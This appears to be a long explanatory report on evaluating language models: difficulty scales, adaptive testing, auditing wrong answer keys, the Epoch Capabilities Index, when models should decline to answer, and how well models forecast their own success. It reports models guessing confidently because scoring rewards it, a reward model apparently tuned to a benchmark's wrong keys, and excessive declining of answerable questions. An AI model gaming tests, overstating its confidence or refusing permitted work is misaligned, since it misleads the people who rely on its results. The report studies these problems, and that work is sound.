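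This study scales each benchmark separately, with its easiest item at 0 and its hardest at 1. The two measures therefore describe how a benchmark's items are spread, not how hard the benchmark is overall. A single extreme item can also squeeze all the others together on the scale.

One remedy for mismatch is to remove items from crowded parts of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues did this for eight mathematics benchmarks and compared each one's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven combined. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random raised it only to 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Removing items made little difference for benchmarks that already agreed well with the others.

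Sun and colleagues built BenchFill to fill these gaps. A language model rewrites existing items, aiming for a difficulty in the middle of a gap. The 12 models attempt each new version, and their results determine its difficulty. The program then rewrites the versions that came closest, for up to eight rounds, and at least three people check the final item. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. The same number of rewrites without this feedback reduced it by 18%, and perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%. These figures don't show how much sooner a filled benchmark would reveal progress in training.

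### Choosing items to suit the model

Instead of giving every model the same items, *adaptive testing* picks each item according to how the model has done so far. An item is most useful when its result is hard to predict. Statisticians measure this with *Fisher information*, which for an item with success probability p is

I(θ) = p′(θ)² / [p(θ)(1 − p(θ))]

where p′(θ) is the slope of the success curve at ability θ. In the one-parameter formula this simplifies to p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when difficulty equals ability, but only 0.0066 when the item is five units too hard or too easy. One well-matched item is then worth about 38 badly matched ones.

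*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to five benchmarks. Its method estimates each item's difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate from the results of more than 3,000 models. A new model starts with an assumed ability of 0 and gets an item of about that difficulty. After each answer, the method updates the ability estimate and picks the next item at random from the five most informative ones left. The test stops when the standard error, 1/√(total information), falls to a chosen level, but always uses between 30 and 500 items.

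The table shows results for the strictest stopping level, a standard error of 0.1, on three of the benchmarks. Each error is the average difference from the ability estimate based on the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Error, adaptive | Error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |

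Li and colleagues report that adaptive testing uses up to 90% fewer items than the full benchmark. However, a random sample of 100 items also uses 98% fewer than HellaSwag's 5,600, so the random sample is a fairer comparison. Adaptive testing needed 30% to 59% fewer items than the random sample, and its ability estimates were more accurate. But when Li and colleagues converted the estimates back into percentage scores, the errors were about the same as with random items, at 2 to 5 percentage points.

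The method's own standard error can be too low. If the standard error were truly 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08, but on HellaSwag and WinoGrande it was about twice that.

Estimates of item difficulty also become less accurate as models change. For one benchmark, Li and colleagues estimated item difficulties using only models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later models. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the tested models came from the same period as those used to estimate difficulty. Anyone who uses an adaptive test for years will need to re-estimate its item difficulties using newer models.

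### Finding wrong answer keys

A question with a wrong answer key can look extremely difficult because the grader marks strong models' correct answers as failures. It may even seem to fill a gap at the hard end of the scale. Item statistics can help distinguish it from a question that is merely hard, because more able models do better on hard questions but often score worse when the key is wrong.

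Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this difference to check 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask a model to pick the better response to a request, and three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. The audit uses results from 114 models and adds a fourth number to the item response formula:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

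Here d is the success probability that an item approaches as ability grows. Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities, using items on which stronger models generally do better. They then hold those abilities fixed and fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. The d = 0 curve falls towards zero as ability rises. If it fits the results better, the method flags the item and ranks it by the size of the difference in fit.

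Of the 200 highest-ranked items, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% had wrong answer keys. The method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them had either a wrong key or no single right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. There are about 20 times as many unflagged items, so the method still missed roughly 500 bad ones.

These hit rates depend on GPT-5.4, which combined several strong models' opinions to decide which keys were wrong. If strong models share a misconception, they will all get a sound question wrong and then agree that its key is wrong. A much simpler method also did well. It ranks items by how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, and 91.5% of its top 200 items had wrong keys.

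Many of the errors came from automatic rules for building benchmarks. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the response marked as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from older benchmarks, whose questions and answer keys had been copied without checking. A third group of errors involved questions with duplicate options or answers that depend on a convention.

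The flagged items can also show that a model's benchmark result is suspect. One reward model, trained to score responses, matched 78% of the detected wrong answer keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of test.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A model that scores 70% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that scores 30% on a hard one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes such scores comparable. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

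expected score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the two-parameter formula with a whole benchmark in place of an item. C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from mostly failed to mostly solved as models' ECI scores rise. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML can therefore compare a wider range of models, while ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply.

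Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and gave GPT-6 Astra 169. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

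GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by three points, which is more than its original lead over Fable 5.1. Small leads on the index mean little because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive, which can change a model's score even if its own results haven't changed.

The ranking also changes from one field to another. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which keep most of the main index's benchmark estimates but use only a model's results in that field. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. A high general score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

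It is less clear what a gain of ten points means. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But *General capability*, an essay on how to chart AI progress, argues that the size of each step depends on the assumptions behind the formula. Comparing the index with human time provides a rough check. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at this rate gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 21 to 32 hours. Its reported horizon is about a working week, which is the same order of magnitude.

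### When models solve nearly everything or nothing

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that this tends to happen within one to three years, but it can happen faster. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

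Near the top of a benchmark, even large gains in ability barely change the score. By Epoch AI's formula, a model with a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should score 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and ten more ECI points would add only 0.2 percentage points. On WeirdML, where scores rise more gradually with ability, the same gain would raise the score from 91% to 96%. Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

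Errors in the answer key matter most on a saturated benchmark. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%. A model that scores 99% must have given some wrong answers that match the key's errors. When scores are this high, reading the remaining failures is more useful than comparing scores.

A nearly solved benchmark gives only a lower limit on the ability of the best models, as METR's task suite did by May 2026. Such a benchmark can still show that a model has reached a certain level, and a falling score can show that an update has damaged the model.

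If no model solves any item, the results cannot rank the models or the items. Human completion times and demand levels can still roughly order the items by difficulty. Unsolved items are worth keeping, since they will help compare models once some models start to solve them.

### Why an even spread is only a default

Sun and colleagues give a mathematical reason for targeting an even spread of difficulties. Suppose one model leads another by a known average amount across the scale, but nobody knows at which difficulties. Only an even spread guarantees that the score will show the full lead, because any other spread gives less weight to some difficulties, and the lead might be concentrated there.

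This argument doesn't apply when users know what they need. If 90% of a company's travel requests are simple return flights, its test should contain mostly simple return flights. An even spread of difficulty would give too much weight to complicated itineraries that its staff rarely book.

The best spread also depends on which models the test has to compare. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on benchmark design, explains that items of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while widely spread items cover a wider range less precisely. The table uses the one-parameter formula to compare two 100-item tests, one with every item at difficulty 0 and the other with items spread evenly from −5 to 5. It gives the standard error of a model's estimated ability on each test.

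| Model's ability | All items at difficulty 0 | Items spread from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The concentrated test is better for ranking models with abilities near 0, while the spread-out test is better for tracking models as they improve over several years.

Whether tasks are evenly spread in difficulty depends on the scale. Tasks that take people 1, 10 and 100 minutes are evenly spaced on METR's logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale of minutes the first two are close together and the third is far away. A designer who wants an even spread must first decide which differences in difficulty should count as equal.

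## When is it better for a model to decline than to answer?

Difficulty scales help predict whether a model will succeed at a task. Whether it should try also depends on how much harm a wrong result would do. A bad restaurant tip matters little to a traveller, but a flight booked for the wrong day can cost hundreds of dollars. If a model has an 80% chance of success at each, it should probably suggest the restaurant and might do better to decline the booking.

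### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns 0. If the success probability is p, the average value of answering is

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Answering is better than declining when this is above 0, which means

p > c / (1 + c)

The number c is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. If a correct booking saves a traveller 20 minutes and a wrong one takes an hour to undo, c is 3, and the model should book only if its success probability is above 0.75.

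An attempt may also use up time or money whether or not it succeeds. If every attempt costs a, the model should attempt the item only when

p > (a + c) / (1 + c)

With a = 0.1 and c = 3, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.775. If a wrong answer does no harm, c is 0, but the threshold is still a. So even an agent that reports its failures honestly should decline a long task that it will almost certainly fail.

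This is a form of Chow's reject rule. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) lists Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies of systems that can decline. Chow assumed the relevant probabilities were fully known. A language model has only an estimate of p, so it can apply the rule correctly and still make a bad decision.

### A cutoff on the difficulty scale

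Under the one-parameter formula, the odds of success are e^(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A success probability of c/(1 + c) corresponds to odds of exactly c. Leaving aside the cost of an attempt, the model should therefore decline every item with a difficulty above

θ − ln c

For a model with an ability of 2 and c = 3, the cutoff is 2 − ln 3, or about 0.90. The table shows how the cutoff changes with the penalty for a wrong answer and the model's ability.

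| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Threshold | Cutoff at ability 2 | Cutoff at ability 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −2.60 | −1.60 |

The weaker model should attempt an item with a difficulty of 1.5 when c is 1, but not when c is 3. The stronger model should attempt it in both cases. A fixed list of tasks to decline will therefore go out of date when the model improves, and it will be wrong for users with different stakes.

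On a four-option question, random guessing pays on average if c is below 1/3, so no such question is too hard to attempt.

The cutoff works only as well as the formula behind it. METR's results showed that items that look equally difficult can have very different success probabilities, so if the model can estimate the probability for a particular item, that is more useful than an estimate for the item's difficulty level.

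### Trading coverage for fewer errors

*Selective prediction* means answering some items and declining the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe such a system by its coverage (the share of items it answers) and its risk (in the simplest case, the error rate among those answers). Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually the error rate.

Suppose a model faces 100 items in five groups of 20, with success probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. It starts with the group it is most likely to get right and adds the others in descending order of probability. The last three columns give its expected total score for different values of c.

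| Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Error rate | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 18 | 16 | **10** |
| 40% | 36 | 4 | 10% | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| 60% | 52 | 8 | 13% | 44 | **28** | −20 |
| 80% | 64 | 16 | 20% | **48** | 16 | −80 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 30% | 40 | −20 | −200 |

The best coverage falls from 80% to 20% as c rises from 1 to 9. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should answer everything.

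It can be hard to quantify how bad an error is. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative, which is to set a maximum error rate and answer as many items as possible within it. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a 2% limit. In the table, a limit of 10% would allow 40% coverage.

An error limit applies to the average over all answers, so it can allow answers that the threshold rule would reject. At 80% coverage, 80% of the model's answers are right, which meets a 75% target. But the last group of questions added has a success probability of only 0.60, and when c is 3, answering that group lowers the score from 28 to 16.

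The benefit of declining also depends on how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it separated them perfectly, the model in the example could answer 70 items without error. If it chose which items to answer at random, its error rate would stay at about 30% however many it answered. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) tested a method that teaches models to decline when they assign low probabilities to their own answers. On 36% of all items, the models answered wrongly with confidence too high for the method to flag.

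### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal* methods can limit how often a model gives a wrong answer, even if its confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose a company has 999 past travel requests with known correct results and wants wrong answers on at most 5% of future requests. It runs the model on the past requests and finds the lowest confidence cutoff at which the model answers no more than 49 of them wrongly. In general, with n past requests, k wrong answers and a limit of α, the cutoff must satisfy

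(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The chance that the model answers the next request wrongly is then at most α, averaged over possible sets of past requests. If the confidence scores are poor, the guarantee still holds, but the model has to decline more often.

This version limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, including those the model declines. With a 5% limit, up to 10% of the model's answers could be wrong if it answers only half the requests. The limit is also an average, so the model could meet it while making many mistakes on complicated itineraries, as long as it makes very few on simple return flights.

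The guarantee requires past and future requests to be *exchangeable*, meaning they are as alike as if someone had shuffled them together. The guarantee can fail when an airline changes its fare rules or customers start sending harder requests. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a conformal method for language models in 2024.

### How tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Since c is 0, the threshold is 0, and a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models still state plausible falsehoods, or *hallucinate*, after training meant to prevent it. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their test scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

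Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some false statements might score 5 or 6.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence target, t, in their instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This reverses the threshold rule by choosing the penalty to produce the desired threshold. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9.

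If the target t is unstated, a model that often declines and one that rarely declines may each be best for a different purpose. Stating it makes the comparison fair, because the best policy at every target is then to answer exactly when the success probability exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

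Their later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how much scoring can matter by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 8% of the credit for a correct one. When told there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini got right with the same instructions.

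The paper also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. With a penalty of 1 for each error, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method, because accuracy fell from 71% to 61%.

### Objections to confidence targets

A model may hallucinate because scoring rewards guessing, or because it lacks the relevant knowledge and fails to detect the gap. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. If the second cause is common, changing the scoring will help less than they hope.

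A model could also follow stated targets in tests and still guess in everyday use, where people rarely mention a target. The *Nature* paper acknowledges this and suggests that tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that wrong answer keys can penalise a model for correctly declining a flawed question. It proposes testing models across the full range of thresholds, so the results do not depend on one arbitrary penalty. This still would not show which threshold suits a particular use, because errors in a hospital and in a travel agency cause different amounts of harm.

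AI companies may have little reason to want more cautious models. Xing argues in an article on ScienceAlert that users want confident answers to any question, and that estimating uncertainty takes more computing than guessing does. Better benchmarks would not change either of these. But a company has a reason to want a model that declines if its customers lose money when the model is wrong, as a travel agency does when it has to refund wrong bookings.

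### Do stated penalties change what models do?

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 multiple-choice questions and told them how many points they would gain or lose for answering correctly, answering wrongly or declining. In one condition, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always best. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They declined 93% to 99% of the time when offered the same payoffs as a pure gamble, with no question to answer.

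The models could therefore work out whether it was better to answer or decline, but often failed to do so while also answering a question. It helped to have them answer, estimate their confidence and decide in separate steps. With a penalty of 8 points for an error, this raised GPT-4o's average score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05, which is still slightly worse than declining every question. When the penalty was small, the separate steps lowered the average score across models, because the models declined questions on which even a random guess would have scored better on average than declining.

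Other studies also found that models respond little to stated penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty from 0 to 100 and found that models mostly kept answering, although their stated confidence was informative enough to support better decisions. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that frontier models almost never declined questions in mathematics, medicine and science, even when warned of severe penalties.

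The *Nature* paper found a clearer response in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which all declined more SimpleQA questions as the stated target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they still answered too many, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. The type of question may partly explain the difference from the other studies, since SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts that a model can either recall or not.

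Models can also learn to decline more often when the stated accuracy target is higher. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on prompts with many different targets, but the model declined about equally often at all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) succeeded with a different training method. When the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the paper's small model declined about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

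### Asking, hedging and handing over

A model often has better options than a flat refusal. *Know Your Limits* treats abstention as a range of behaviours, from a full refusal to a cautious answer with a disclaimer. The threshold rule still applies, but the model should compare answering with the best alternative, which may be worth more than 0.

**Asking for information** is usually best when the user can easily supply what is missing. If a traveller could mean either of two airports, a guess has a 0.5 probability of success and an average value of −1 when c is 3. Suppose answering a question takes the traveller time worth 0.1 points and raises the probability of success to 0.95. Asking is then worth 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.70, which is better than guessing or declining.

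**A partial or hedged answer** gives up some detail for a better chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering "Sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day. A model can also give its best guess and state its confidence, but this works only if the user takes that confidence level seriously. For people who ignore it, withholding a very uncertain answer may be better, according to the *Nature* paper.

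**Handing over** means passing the request to a person or another system. If c = 3 and a human travel agent can complete the booking at an average value of 0.62 after costs, the model should attempt it only when its success probability is above 0.905. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes handing over in medicine, where an algorithm gives guidance on easy cases and a clinician takes the difficult ones. When one model declines a question, Mohamadi and colleagues pass it to another model or ask the same model again.

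When a model declines a task, whoever takes it over needs to know why. *EARS* (2026) describes a shopping platform's business assistant, in which a coordinating model sends requests to smaller specialised models. Xie, Lu and colleagues trained the smaller models to report whether a request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed a missing capability or belonged with another model. The coordinator could then ask the user, reroute the request or fall back on another method. The share of responses that passed the tests rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Appropriate refusals counted as passes, so this figure measures how well the smaller models handled requests, not how many tasks they completed.

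### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines everything never gives a wrong answer, but it is useless. Declining an item with success probability p above the threshold loses p(1 + c) − c points on average. With c = 3 and p = 0.95, the loss is 0.80 points, most of the value of a correct answer.

Giving a model the option to decline can lose many correct answers. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o first answered 63.7% of 2,000 SimpleQA questions correctly. When it later had the option to decline, it declined 85% of the questions it had got wrong, but also 65% of those it had got right.

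Whether this was too cautious depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If GPT-4o's remaining answers stayed the same, it would get about 22% of the questions right and 6% wrong. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains (c = 1), its score per 100 questions would fall from 27 to 17. If a wrong answer loses three times as many (c = 3), its score would rise from −45 to 5. Declining this often raises the score only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.35 times what a correct one gains.

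*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence was a far better predictor of whether it would decline than the question's difficulty was. But GPT-4o shifted gradually from answering to declining as its confidence fell, rather than at a sharp threshold. A model that behaves this way will decline some questions it should attempt and attempt some it should decline, even if its average level of caution is right.

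### Questions with no valid answer

If a question has no valid answer, any definite answer has zero probability of being correct, so under the threshold rule the model should decline whenever an error or an attempt has a downside. Such questions are hard to recognise because a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question has a false premise, as Wagner's tests showed.

It can help to estimate separately the probability that the question has a valid answer. The probability of success is that estimate times the probability that the model's answer is right if a valid one exists. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a flight's departure time, assuming the flight exists, but there is a 30% chance that it doesn't. The probability of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, which is too low to justify answering when c is 3.

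OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, states that even more capable models will never reach 100% accuracy because some real-world questions are inherently unanswerable. It adds that models can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

A benchmark can also count it as correct when a model recognises that a question can't be answered from the information given. The *Nature* paper gives an example from BBQ, a test of social bias. Two people of different religions run from a bombing, and the question asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell, and a model that chooses it earns full credit.

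In everyday use, the most helpful reply to a flawed request usually explains what is wrong with it. If a traveller asks for a Sunday flight on a route with no Sunday service, it is more useful to say that the airline doesn't fly that day and that there are seats on Monday than to say "I don't know".

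## Can models tell in advance what they can and cannot do?

To apply the threshold rule for declining, a model must estimate its chance of success before it starts work. Models easily recognise that some requests are impossible, such as asking a text-only program to change a tyre. They are much worse at predicting which hard but possible tasks they will complete, and they usually overestimate how often they will succeed.

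### Recognising impossible requests

*Recognizing Limits* (Zhang et al., 2025), the final version of *Defining Boundaries*, divides the tasks that a text-only model cannot do into four types: physical action, such as changing a car tyre; digital action, such as booking a flight; work with non-text data, such as translating the speech in a video; and tasks that presuppose self-awareness, such as describing a time when the model surprised others.

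GPT-4 generated infeasible requests of each type, and feasible ones for comparison. After removing near-duplicates and matching the two groups for length, Zhang and colleagues had 1,850 feasible and 1,898 infeasible requests. They asked four models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each request was feasible.

When GPT-4 gave this rating without attempting the request, its AUROC was 0.965. The largest Llama 2 model reached 0.927, PaLM 2 reached 0.913 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.858. When GPT-4 attempted the request first, its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.967. GPT-4 still reached 0.941 on 400 requests generated by GPT-3.5, which removed any advantage it might have had from rating requests it had written itself.

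The test used models from early 2024 and was easier than it may sound, because the labels came from the four definitions, not from attempts at the tasks. The wording of a request to change a tyre is enough to classify it, but a booking that an agent gets wrong four times out of five looks much like one it usually gets right. Current models also routinely take digital actions and handle non-text data, thanks to tools and multimodal input.

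A model may also recognise an impossible request when asked about it, yet fail to decline it unprompted. GPT-4o declined only about 58% of a separate set of infeasible requests when given no hint that some might be impossible.

Zhang and colleagues tried to train two small models to decline infeasible requests. In their best method, they found the training examples that asked for something infeasible, about 7.5% of the total, and replaced the answers with refusals. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way declined 73.5% of infeasible requests, compared with 13% after ordinary training. When they put the same number of refusals on randomly chosen examples, the model declined only 14%. When they added new infeasible requests with refusals, it declined 17.5%, probably because the original examples still taught it to answer such requests.

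The training lowered the share of answers that GPT-4o judged better than a reference model's from 55% to 44%. The trained model also declined 8.1% of feasible requests, compared with 7.0% for the ordinary model. It had learned to decline certain kinds of request, which is useful only as long as those kinds remain infeasible.

### Ways to obtain a forecast

The simplest way to predict whether a model can do a task is to ask it. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Researchers can also run the model several times and measure how often its answers agree. If 9 of 10 runs choose the same itinerary, the model is probably more reliable than if they choose six different ones. But this requires attempting the task several times, so it saves no effort on a long task, and a model that misreads a fare rule the same way every time will look reliable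 despite being wrong.

The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are another source. Obtaining them takes no extra computation, but many companies do not release them, and they can be low just because there are many ways to word a correct answer. Finally, researchers can use the classifier described earlier, which predicts success from a model's internal activations before the model writes anything.

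Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is an early study of two of these approaches. In one experiment, a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that the answer was true. In another, a trained predictor estimated the model's chance of being correct before the model answered. The predictor worked partly on new kinds of question but was poorly calibrated on them. The main support for the optimistic title is that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

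Different measures of a model's confidence can give conflicting forecasts of whether it will succeed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence and token probabilities measure different things, and that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence as a number. It adds that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the reward models used in such training give confident replies higher scores.

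In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that training can change which method best predicts an agent's success. A small Qwen agent worked through household tasks, text adventures and online shopping, and at each step stated how confident it was that it would succeed. Before training, its stated confidence was about as accurate as guessing, and its token probabilities predicted success better. Training rewarded the agent when its stated confidence matched the final result, and afterwards stated confidence was the better predictor in all three settings.

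### Ranking tasks and putting the right number on them

To forecast its success usefully, a model has to rank tasks by how likely it is to complete them, which AUROC measures, and give each an accurate probability, which calibration measures. Suppose a travel agent's model forecasts a 99% chance of success on simple return trips, 90% on multi-city trips and 80% on group bookings, but the true rates are 80%, 50% and 20%. The model ranks the three correctly, but if it attempts every task with a forecast of at least 75%, it will attempt all three kinds of booking when it should attempt only simple return trips.

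The company can fix this by recording results and replacing each forecast with the past success rate of bookings that received that forecast. If the model gives every booking the same forecast, however, this correction can't show which bookings are more likely to succeed.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished attempts at software tasks and estimated the probability that each had succeeded. Its estimates were off by about 42 percentage points on average. A standard rescaling method cut this error to about 1 point, but rescaling keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Because the estimates held so little information about which attempts had worked, most of the rescaled ones would have been close to the average success rate of 35%, whether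 or not the attempt had succeeded.

Hathidara's training raised the AUROC on online shopping from 0.46 to 0.85, and by smaller amounts in the other two settings. Part of the agent's apparent skill at ranking arose because steps late in a long run usually belong to failing attempts. A formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained agent's confidence in two of the three settings.

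When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts and controlled for this effect, the agent's confidence at the first step helped predict which tasks it would complete. The agent was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first ability is enough for deciding whether to start, but deciding whether to stop halfway also requires the second.

### Forecasts before the first attempt

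In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. The researchers warned the models that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. The models attempted the tasks separately, so they could not base their forecasts on a draft solution. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while forecasting.

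Every model was overconfident, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting than older ones. Claude models became less overconfident and better at ranking the tasks from one generation to the next.

Kaddour and colleagues tested stronger models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files in a real software project. A copy of the model read the task and the project's code, without running anything, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models for forecasts based on the task description alone. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model attempted each task 32 times.

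| Model | Test | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 70% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 99% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 64% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the forecasts also ranked the tasks poorly. The AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With only 100 tasks, even the two higher figures could have come from guessing. Comparing forecasts across models would not have helped much either, because all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

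The *Brier score* combines both skills in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.33 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.34. They would have scored better, about 0.23 and 0.20, if each had forecast its own average success rate for every task, although a user would need some past results to know that rate.

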